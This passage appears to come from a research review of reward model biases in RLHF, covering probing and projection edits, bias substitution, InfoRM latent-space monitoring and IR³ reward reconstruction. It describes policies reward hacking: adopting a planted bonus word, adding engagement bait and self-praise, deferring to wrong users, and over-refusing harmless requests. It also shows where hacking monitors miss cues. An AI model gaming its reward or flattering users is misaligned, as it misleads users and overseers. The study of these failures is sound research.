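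Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same when the gap between scores changes. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed in any of the three Skywork models. Smaller gaps act like a larger KL penalty coefficient (β), so a policy trained on the edited scores would drift less from its starting model unless developers rescaled them. If that policy showed less bias, the improvement could be partly due to weaker optimization rather than to removing the hedging direction.

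To test for position bias, the researchers moved the correct option to different places in a list and measured accuracy at each one. DeBERTa strongly favored the last option, and the newer models tended to favor the first over the last. When the options were written within a sentence, Skywork-Llama's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24 points between first and last place. The projection reduced this gap to 19 points. It worked much better on DeBERTa, where it reduced the gap from 37 points to 9.

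### Agreement with the user

The agreement test used only questions that a reward model got right when the user gave no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong option, the models favored it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The paper describes the newer models as substantially better than DeBERTa, but the AllenAI model's rate was 58%.

DeBERTa's 63% may partly reflect unstable scores. When the user suggested the *correct* option, which DeBERTa had already ranked first, it kept it first only 60% of the time. AllenAI's model did so 99.6% of the time, so its 58% is much clearer evidence of deference to the user.

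The researchers fitted a probe to distinguish answers that repeat the user's suggestion from answers that don't, then removed the probe's direction. The table averages the four benchmarks with equal weight. Its last column covers questions that the model got wrong without help and for which the user suggested the right answer.

| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion (%) | Accepts a right suggestion it needed (%) |
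|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| AllenAI | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |

Helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement in every model, so Fein and colleagues argue that a linear edit cannot remove agreement without also removing useful signals.

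Some of that loss would follow from any successful edit, because the last column contains only questions that the model gets wrong on its own. A reward model that stopped deferring to the user would lose the help of the user's suggestions and still get these questions wrong. The other column has stronger evidence of failure. AllenAI's model still accepted wrong suggestions about half the time, and on GSM8K its rate rose from 76% to 89%.

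### Biases that yield to a linear edit and biases that resist it

The paper sorts biases by whether this kind of edit works. It calls length, hedging and position "low-complexity", and agreement and model style "high-complexity". Model style means that a reward model's score correlates with how much more probable an answer is under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. Quality could explain some of this, since text that is probable under a good language model may also be better.

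Classifying cues by whether the edit works can't explain why the edit fails, so Fein and colleagues looked for separate evidence with iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of hidden states apart, projected out the direction it used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated. If a cue occupies one direction, the second classifier should do no better than guessing. The table gives the range of classifier scores across the five reward models, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

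| Groups compared | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position in the list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The paper classifies the biases more neatly than its results support. It puts style and position in different classes, although the results for the two are similar, with moderate separation that mostly disappears after one projection.

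The agreement row also compares different groups from the probe that failed, which separated agreement from disagreement. This row compares agreement with wrong suggestions to agreement with right ones. The low scores suggest that the last layer represents both kinds of agreement similarly, which would explain why the edit removed both. They don't show that agreement in general is nonlinear or spread over many directions.

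Linear probes may also understate what the model distinguishes. A reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so its hidden states can separate right from wrong answers within each question even if a single probe can't separate them across all questions.

### A nonlinear bias or a poor probe

*LEACE* (2023) proves a result that limits what the iterative test can show. A linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups have different average hidden states. Projecting out the difference of means makes the averages equal, as in the worked example. For a cue with two groups, one such projection is therefore always enough to prevent a linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the projection, however complicated the cue.

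Iterative projection needs more rounds because a trained classifier may use a direction other than the difference of means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the means protected gender information about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection. The 0.77 that remained for length in Skywork-Qwen 0.6B may therefore only mean that the first classifier missed the difference of means, and doesn't show that a one-direction edit can't remove length.

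*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out two limits of this guarantee. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the cue, and a linear score can rank the groups differently even when their averages are equal. Suppose ten verbose answers all score 0, while nine concise answers score −1 and one scores 9. Both groups average 0, but a verbose answer outscores a concise one 90% of the time. This matters for reward models because preference accuracy and best-of-N selection both depend on ranking.

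By the same theorem, agreeing and disagreeing answers have equal average scores after the edit, at least on the data used to fit the probe. The remaining wrong choices must come from variation around those averages or from differences between the fitting and test questions, and neither requires agreement to be encoded nonlinearly. If the suggestions in the fitting data were right more often or less often than they were wrong, the probe would also have captured correctness.

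Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with different labels. They found that a probe trained on examples of agreement and disagreement on subjective questions penalized all agreement. So they added movie-review questions on which only agreement with a user who was wrong counted as sycophantic, along with open-ended answers and feedback on poems. With about 400 examples in total, a probe on a middle layer classified 94% of test cases correctly.

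"Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy" subtracts a multiple of a sycophancy probe's output from the reward and uses the result to pick the best of up to 32 comments on a poem. With the original UltraRM reward model, a user's stated liking or dislike of the poem influenced the tone of the chosen comment more as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, it influenced the tone less. This is evidence that a linear signal inside a reward model can be used to reduce one form of sycophancy. But the poem test has no correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also reduced useful agreement.

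Work on language models also suggests that the choice of layer matters. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with correct claims and agreement with incorrect ones, using simple questions that the model could answer. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity fell to 0.07, and linear probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. Adding either direction to the model's activations mainly changed the corresponding kind of agreement. The researchers saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, from which two of the five reward models are derived.

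*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used the same contrast as the failed probe, agreement against disagreement, to find a direction in the activations of a Llama 3 chat model. Pushing the model along this direction toward disagreement cut its agreement by 89% on topics where it had endorsed whichever side the user took, and cut its agreement with established facts by 14%. The activations for these two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but the direction overlapped about equally with both.

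Buchan raises the possibility that individual attention heads carry the distinction and that adding their outputs into the hidden state dilutes it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits probes to both single heads and whole layers to find where language models represent sycophancy.

Together, these results suggest that the failure more likely came from a poor choice of contrast and layer. Fein and colleagues could still be right about the last layer. That layer is the reward head's only input, so if it doesn't distinguish deference from justified agreement, changing the head's weights can't separate them.

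An edit in an earlier layer might work, but its effect on the score would be less predictable. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found bias signals mainly in early layers and reduced several biases by editing fewer than 2% of neurons, without losing benchmark performance. For agreement, the direct test would be to fit a probe in a reward model's middle layers that distinguishes agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, remove the direction it finds, and measure both kinds of agreement afterwards.

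Fein and colleagues also say that they did not examine how far policies learn these biases during RLHF, which may depend on the starting model, the training algorithm and the sampling method. Their best-of-64 tests only select among answers that an unchanged model has written. A policy in training can produce new answers, and it may shift to another cue when one is removed from the reward.

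## Whether optimization exploits the cues found in the reward model

A reward model can favor a cue that no policy learns to use. A policy can exploit the cue only if the cue appears in some of its answers and raises their reward, and if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is low enough.

Training can reinforce a cue only if the policy writes answers that contain it. If a policy writes eight answers to each prompt and 1% of its answers contain the cue, only about 8% of prompts will produce an answer with the cue that training can compare with answers without it.

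A cue needs a larger reward to spread if it conflicts with something else the reward model favors. A policy can add a bullet list to a good answer and be rewarded for both, so lists can spread even when quality adds far more reward. But a policy that agrees with a user who is wrong gives up the reward for the correct answer. The length of training also matters, since a short run may end before a small bonus has a visible effect.

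### A bonus for one word

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested how quickly policies would adopt a planted cue, the word "absolutely". They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a "thinking" version that writes out its reasoning before each answer and a "non-thinking" version that answers directly. The grader scored only the answer in both cases. It was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model that Nadaf examined, with a bonus of 6.81 points (half a standard deviation) added for any answer containing the word. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it.

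| Training step | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

The drift penalty was far too small to prevent this. Going from 3% to 95% adds about 3.1 units of KL. At the coefficient of 0.001 that the paper lists for these runs, the penalty lowers the score by 0.003 points, while the extra bonus averages 6.3 points. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the scores for each prompt, which changes the ratio of bonus to penalty, but the penalty is still far too small.

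Once the two models began adopting the word, they did so about equally fast, each going from 15–19% to 95–96% in 30 steps. The thinking model started about 30 steps sooner, even though it used the word less at first. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that thinking models seem to exploit a flawed reward earlier. They don't test why, and the earlier start may partly be luck, since they report no repeat runs and the thinking model initially used the word only about five times in the 512 answers at each step.

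This experiment is close to a best case for exploitation because all three conditions held by design: the word fits into any answer, the bonus is constant, and the starting models already used the word occasionally. The bonus came from a rule outside the reward model, so the experiment can't connect the policy's use of the word to anything in the reward model's activations.

### Lists, length and closing offers

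Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for suspicious behaviors after training with no planted bonus. The table shows how much each increased from the start to the end of reinforcement learning.

| Habit | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Answers ending with an offer to continue (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
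| Answers praising themselves (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

The researchers call the closing offers "engagement bait". They did not score matched answers with and without these habits, so they don't show that the habits affect Skywork's score. Some of the extra length may have been useful. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, the win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 26.8% to 46.7% for the non-thinking model and from 29.7% to 52.3% for the thinking model.

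Other abilities got worse. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the non-thinking model fell from 50.5 to 36.8 and the thinking model from 56.0 to 36.4. The researchers say the scores fell because the reward model has difficulty judging whether an answer followed such instructions.

*SteerRM* found that a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B favors Markdown, so an increase in lists was to be expected. But the thinking policy added fewer than half as many bullet points as the non-thinking one. Both were trained with the same reward model, prompts and algorithm, so analyzing the reward model alone could not have predicted this difference.

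### Removing one of two correlated cues

Correcting one cue in the reward model can change how the policy uses other cues. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* when the true reward fails to improve. They argue that the policy is still under the same pressure to raise its score after the correction, so it shifts to whatever correlated cues remain.

Their simplest case has an exact solution. It assumes that training reaches the KL-penalized optimum, that the score is a weighted sum of a few properties, and that these properties are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers. Suppose the score is

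r = 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence + 1.0 × quality,

while the true reward is quality alone. Measure each property in standard deviations from the starting average. Let length have a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and 0.2 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and β is 1.

The optimal policy's average for a property is that property's own weight plus each other property's weight times its correlation with that property, all divided by β. Confidence therefore averages 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and this rises to 0.3 after a developer removes the length term from the score.

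| Average under the optimal policy | With the length term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Quality | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The correction makes the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and slightly worse. Quality falls because longer answers were somewhat better.

"Redirected pressure" is a slightly misleading description of this, because the reward for confidence stayed at 0.3 per unit. Confidence rose because the reward for length was no longer lowering it. In general, removing a length weight of *a* changes the other cue by −ρ*a*/β, where ρ is the correlation between the two cues. This change doesn't depend on the other cue's own weight, so confidence would have risen by 0.2 even if the reward model had given it no weight.

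The sign of ρ determines whether confidence rises or falls. If longer answers were more confident (ρ = +0.4), the same correction would reduce confidence from 0.5 to 0.3. The policy would then use both cues less, but this would still be bias substitution under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, which counts any increase or decrease in another spurious cue. Developers would mainly want to know about increases in other cues.

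### The evidence for confidence and sycophancy

The main test with a real policy is the length-penalty experiment described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues used the Skywork V2 reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens;
- average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
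- the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65;
- accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can have harmful side effects, but weaker evidence that the policy switched from exploiting one cue to exploiting another. The researchers chose the penalties in advance and did not match them to the reward model's measured bias, so the larger one may have created a new preference for short answers. Hedges also take up tokens, so a length penalty encourages the policy to drop them whether or not the reward model scores confident answers higher.

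Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including a Skywork V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked correct answers lower when they contained hedging. Yet in the runs without a penalty, training against such a model left the policy's stated confidence at its starting level. Stated confidence isn't the same measure as hedged wording, but it seems the policy did not exploit the reward model's preference for unhedged answers, at least at β = 0.02 and within 600 steps.

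For sycophancy, the evidence is only a correlation. Lamparth and colleagues gave eight language models posts about personal conflicts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, and collected 14,375 answers. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway averaged 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. When the models gave a yes-or-no verdict separately, the difference was only 15 characters and was not statistically reliable.

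By the formula above, a reward model that stops rewarding length should produce more endorsement. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy flipped its answers in a sycophancy test. This result doesn't refute the prediction, because that test differs from the Reddit one, but no training result supports the prediction yet.

### Why the starting policy matters

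Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the usual benchmarks can't detect bias substitution. They construct four starting policies and work out what happens when each is trained against the same corrected reward model. The first policy improves in quality, and no other spurious cue changes. The second also improves, but a second cue changes. The third doesn't improve, and a second cue changes. The fourth gets worse, though no other cue changes. The reward model's score on a fixed set of test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer.

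The same argument applies to the methods in the previous sections. Only the starting policy differs between the four cases, so an SAE decomposition, a probe or an ablation of the reward model would give the same result in all four. These methods can show which properties the score depends on, but predicting whether optimization will exploit them also requires knowing how often those properties occur, and alongside which others, in the answers of the policy being trained.

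Shapira and colleagues' formula can provide some of this from samples of the starting policy, but a modest sample may contain none of the few very high-scoring answers that can largely determine the prediction.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections. None included enough information about other cues to rule out the substitution of one cue for another, and none included a measurement of confidence after optimization. They also cite an earlier comparison in which training with the reward model that had the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

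### A reward model with an information bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to keep irrelevant information out of the score. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an encoder that maps each answer to a compact layer called the latent space, giving a mean m and a spread s for each coordinate. The model draws a random value from each of these distributions, and a small network turns the values into a score.

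Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge for every coordinate:

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every answer adds no penalty and carries no information. One with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3, multiplied by a weight that the developers choose. Training therefore favors encoding a property only if it improves preference prediction enough to offset the penalty.

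InfoRM's bottleneck removes only information that doesn't predict people's choices. Length often does predict them and takes few bits to encode, so InfoRM is likely to keep it. The bottleneck should work better against quirks that a reward model memorized from a few training examples.

The benchmark results fit this reading but don't establish it. Across four base language models, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than a standard reward model on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style, it gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points. However, the overall RM-Bench score is a poor measure of formatting bias, since it barely changed when *SteerRM* reduced that bias.

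### Hacked answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues then used the latent space to monitor policies during training. They encoded answers from the starting policy and computed their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a later answer with latent vector z, they measured the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the starting answers vary little. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has 0.1, moving by 0.5 along the first gives a distance of 0.5, and moving by 0.5 along the second gives a distance of 5.

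GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these answers were much further from the starting distribution than the other answers from the same trained policies. The researchers flagged an answer when its distance would occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution. During training against a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first, then rose sharply. Late in those runs, GPT-4 also preferred the trained policy over the starting one less often.

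Outliers in InfoRM's latent space link a reward model's activations to a policy's later behavior, but they don't show which cue the policy exploited. The clearest outliers appeared when InfoRM processed answers from policies trained against a *standard* reward model, so InfoRM was detecting hacking of a different model. Outliers in the standard model's own latent space did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

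An outlier may also be a good answer, because a policy that learned to write much better answers than its starting model could move away from the original distribution too. GPT-4's labels help to rule this out, but GPT-4 labeled both hacking and overall quality, and its criteria cover mostly obvious failures.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. With Llama 2 7B as the policy, InfoRM with the penalty won 39.2% and lost 16.3% of comparisons with InfoRM alone on prompts about harmful requests. On prompts asking for help, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The share of flagged answers also fell, which is unsurprising because the penalty targets the same distance used to flag them.

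On harmful requests, the policy trained with InfoRM alone lost more often than it won against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, for two of the four language models. InfoRM won easily on requests for help, where the researchers think the KL penalty restricted useful changes. The late decline under the standard reward model occurred in runs without a KL penalty, and adding one reduced it. The reward model had the same flaws with or without the penalty, so whether the policy exploited them depended partly on how strongly training penalized drift from the initial policy.

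The distance measure would probably miss some of the cues in this section. For example, 3% of the non-thinking model's original answers contained "absolutely", so an answer with the word isn't unusual. If the latent space doesn't encode the word, answers with and without it have nearly the same distance, and a policy could go from using it in 3% of answers to 95% without raising the flagged share.

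## Reconstructing the exploited reward from the policy's behavior

Miao and colleagues' distance measure flags hacked answers but doesn't show which cue the policy exploited. Beigi and colleagues designed *IR³* (February 2026) to identify the cue. They don't need access to the reward model, only the policy's answers to the same prompts before and after training. They use these answers to fit a new reward network that accounts for how the policy changed. They then split its score into SAE features, pick out the features associated with hacking, and retrain the policy with those features removed or penalized.

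Working backward from behavior to a reward is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) had already applied it to small Pythia models trained to avoid toxic text. Beigi and colleagues call their version *contrastive* because the network learns by comparing the two policies' answers.

### Picking out the trained policy's answer

The method starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

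π_E(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y))/Z,

where π_E is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting one, and R = r/β is the reward measured in units of the drift penalty. Fitting R directly would require Z, which is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute that.

Instead, the researchers take one answer from the trained policy and K answers from the starting policy, and train the network to tell which one came from the trained policy. If it was answer i, the probability of drawing this particular set is

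π_E(yᵢ) × (π₀ of all the other answers) = exp(R(yᵢ)) × (π₀ of all the answers, multiplied together)/Z.

The last factor is the same whichever answer came from the trained policy. Bayes' rule divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so the factor cancels and takes Z with it:

P(answer i came from the trained policy) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(yⱼ)).

The training loss is −log of this probability for the correct answer. When K = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry loss with the trained policy's answer as the "chosen" one.

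As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the set contains one of each.

| Answer | π₀ | exp(R) | π_E | Chance that it came from π_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 1 | 0.26 | 1/7 |
| Short, then restated | 0.30 | 2 | 0.32 | 2/7 |
| Restated, with caveats | 0.20 | 4 | 0.42 | 4/7 |

Here Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. The probability of drawing the set with the third answer from the trained policy is 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.063. For the second answer it is 0.032, and for the first it is 0.016. These probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the same as the exp(R) column, so the exp(R) values give the same 4/7 without Z or the starting probabilities.

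Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that a ranking loss of this kind recovers the right probabilities with any number of comparison answers K ≥ 1. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a score flexible enough to fit those probabilities, and a sampling distribution that gives every possible answer some chance of being drawn for comparison. Extra comparison answers only make learning more efficient. In *IR³*, increasing K from 1 to 4 raised the rank correlation with the true reward from 0.86 to 0.89. Increasing K to 16 raised it to 0.90 but took about four times as much compute as K = 4.

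### Checking the reconstruction against known rewards

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B against five existing reward models, then tried to recover each one from the policy's answers. They used about 50,000 pairs of answers and four comparison answers per set, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the reconstructed and true scores, and the overlap between the top 10% of answers under each. For the last column, GPT-4 compared the original trained policy with a new one trained on the reconstructed reward, so 50% means the two did equally well.

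| Reward model | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Win rate of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The abstract gives a correlation of 0.89, which is the highest of the five rank correlations. Their average is about 0.86, but the average of the Pearson correlations rounds to 0.89. ArmoRM is the hardest to recover, perhaps because its weights change from prompt to prompt.

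A high correlation with the true reward is weak evidence that a reconstruction has captured surface cues. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 and half the answers get a 0.5-point bonus for bullet points, the bonus accounts for less than 1% of the variance. A reconstruction could miss it entirely and still correlate above 0.99 with the true reward. Yet the bonus can lead a policy to use bullet points in most of its answers when the KL penalty coefficient β is low.

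Training a new policy on the reconstructed reward is a better test, because training amplifies small differences in reward. GPT-4 judged the new policies to be very close to the originals. Their KL divergences from the originals look less impressive when compared with the untrained model's. They ranged from 0.021 to 0.034, which Beigi and colleagues take as a sign of near-equivalence. But in their comparison of methods, the untrained model's divergence was only 0.046, and training on the reconstructed reward reduced it to 0.024, so by this measure it reproduced about half of the change made by the original training.

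In the same comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, got closer to the original, at 0.018. Beigi and colleagues expected this, but they wanted an explicit network that an SAE could decompose. DPO's implied reward is the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities, which is hard to break into parts.

### An SAE that has to preserve the score

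The SAE reads the layer just before the network's linear head, where a score splits exactly into feature contributions plus an error. To keep that error small, Beigi and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(η·h − η·ĥ)² + a penalty for features that almost never fire.

The middle term penalizes the SAE for changing the score. It adds λ to the loss when an error shifts the score by one point, and nothing when an error of the same length is perpendicular to η.

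The middle term preserves the total score but not its division among features. If an SAE attributes 0.5 points too many to "verbosity" and 0.5 too few to "caveats", the middle term adds no penalty, because the two errors cancel in the score.

### The hacking index

To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers need 100 to 500 answers already labeled as hacked. For each feature, they compute a hacking index, which is high when the feature contributes an unusually large amount to those answers' scores. They then draw 1,000 random sets of the same size from the SAE's general training data and compute the same index for each set. The feature's p-value is the share of random sets whose index is at least as high as that of the hacked answers.

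This test covers thousands of features, so some will look significant by chance. Beigi and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and applies a stricter cutoff when few features stand out. This should keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

Comparing each feature with only 1,000 random sets may not screen out features unrelated to hacking. An unrelated feature has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating every random set, which gives it a p-value of exactly zero and passes any cutoff. In a dictionary of 16,384 active features, the size used in *SAFER*, about 16 unrelated features would pass this way. The researchers flagged only 22 features in one experiment and 19 in another, so the number of random sets matters a good deal. Using many more random sets would fix the problem.

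The 22 features came from a policy trained against a reward model that favored length. GPT-4o described each one after reading the 100 passages that activated it most, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions:

- verbose elaboration (8 features);
- redundant restatement (6);
- unnecessary caveats (5);
- list-like padding (3).

The 19 came from a policy that refused too many harmless requests. They fell into three groups: refusal templates (7), deference and hedging (7), and appeals to safety (5).

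The method broke a broad fault into specific habits, which a word count can't do. Beigi and colleagues say it found these patterns without guidance on what to look for, but the labeled examples already marked which answers were bad. GPT-4o also labeled the features using passages from hacked answers only, so it would have labeled a feature for detailed explanation as padding even if that feature were just as active on good long answers. Passages from good answers would show whether the "unnecessary caveats" feature also fires on necessary caveats.

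They acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea in advance of what hacking looks like, which limits the method's use for hacks nobody has anticipated. The features are learned without supervision, but choosing among them depends on these examples.

### Detecting hacked answers

Each answer's hacking score is the sum of the flagged features' contributions. The table shows how often a randomly chosen hacked answer ranks above a randomly chosen normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. "Simple rule" is a check, such as length, tailored to the type of hacking. The first row comes from an artificial setup in which the researchers know both the flawed reward and the true one.

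| Type of hacking | Flawed reward | Simple rule | *IR³* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Over-refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

*IR³* does best throughout, although its lead over the simple rule shrinks to 0.09 for length. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only *IR³* learned from the labeled hacked answers. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that counts words and phrases, trained on the same few hundred examples. Beigi and colleagues don't include one, although such a classifier did well on Nagilla and colleagues' reasoning data.

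The abstract also claims that *IR³* identifies hacking features with over 90% precision. None of the paper's tables reports this precision, and calculating it would require knowing which features actually cause hacking. The closest figure is for answers, where the area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the average precision over all cutoffs) was between 0.78 and 0.84.

### Removing the flagged features from the reward

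The researchers tried four repairs. *Clean reward* retrains the policy on the reconstructed score without the flagged features. *Adversarial shaping* also subtracts a penalty when those features contribute. *Constrained optimization* raises the penalty while the average hacking score is above a ceiling and lowers it otherwise. *Distillation* avoids reinforcement learning. It samples 16 answers per prompt from the hacked policy, keeps the one with the best corrected score if that answer's hacking score is low enough, and fine-tunes the policy on the answers it kept.

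In the table, "gap" is the flawed reward minus the true reward in the artificial setup. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the policy refused in the over-refusal setup.

| Method | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
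| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial shaping | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Constrained optimization | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Adversarial shaping cut the gap between the flawed and true rewards by 78%. The true reward rose by 0.86 while the flawed one fell by 0.59, so the gap did not shrink only because the policy earned less of the flawed reward. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the policy did not become less cautious in general.

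This is the best evidence that the flagged features are related to the hacking. It would be stronger with a control that penalized the same number of random features, since random features repaired a third of the paraphrase failures in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Some of the improvement could also come from a stronger KL penalty keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The three *IR³* repairs that use reinforcement learning started with a KL coefficient of 0.1, while the KL baseline in the table used 0.02, though the coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the rewards may have different scales.

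According to the abstract, the repaired models keep their capabilities within 3% of the original, but the paper reports no benchmark scores for them. It reports scores only for the policies trained on the full reconstructed reward, which stayed within 0.6 points of the originals on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics.

### A third network

*IR³* decomposes a third network, separate from the original reward model and the policy, into features. Beigi and colleagues trained this network to explain how the trained policy's answers differ from the starting policy's. If it has a feature for unnecessary caveats, then caveats help to distinguish the two policies. The original reward model may have rewarded caveats directly, or it may have rewarded length, with caveats as a by-product. The policy itself may have no feature for caveats.

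When the researchers replaced the language model underneath the reward network with Mistral 7B and then with Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation stayed at 0.88 to 0.89. They present this as a strength, and it is one for reconstructing scores. But it also shows that networks with quite different hidden states can explain the behavior equally well, so the features of any one network are poor evidence about the policy's hidden states.

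The reconstruction also follows what the policy has learned so far, which can differ from what the grader rewards. Bhaskar and colleagues' planted bonus for the word "absolutely" gives an example. If nothing else about the non-thinking policy had changed, the reconstructed reward for the word would be the change in its log-odds since the start of training:

- 0 at step 40;
- 2.0 at step 70;
- 6.4 at step 100.

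The bonus was the same at all three steps. At the optimum, the reconstruction would equal the bonus divided by β, or 6,810. An audit at step 40 would have found no reward for the word, yet by step 100 nearly every answer contained it. The opposite error is also possible, because a habit the policy picked up by accident during training will look as though the grader had rewarded it.

Beigi and colleagues had access to all five original reward models, so they could have tested whether their reconstructions matched them. Using the original reward model to score matched answers, with and without an unnecessary caveat, would show whether it also gives higher scores to answers with caveats or only the reconstruction does.

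### Several rewards for the same behavior

Even with perfect data, behavior doesn't determine a unique reward, which is called the *identifiability problem*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources: a constant reward makes every behavior optimal, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and two quite different rewards can favor the same behavior.

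Under a KL penalty, a policy trained on a constant reward would stay at its starting point, so any change in behavior rules out a constant reward. Doubling the reward would move the optimal policy further from that point, so the size of the change determines the reward's scale in units of β, the penalty's coefficient.

The reward is still undetermined by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the optimal policy nor the contrastive loss. Beigi and colleagues prove that nothing else is undetermined if the network matches the probabilities for every possible set of answers. They therefore respond to the identifiability problem by arguing that differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are unique, and so is the gradient of the reward with respect to the answer.

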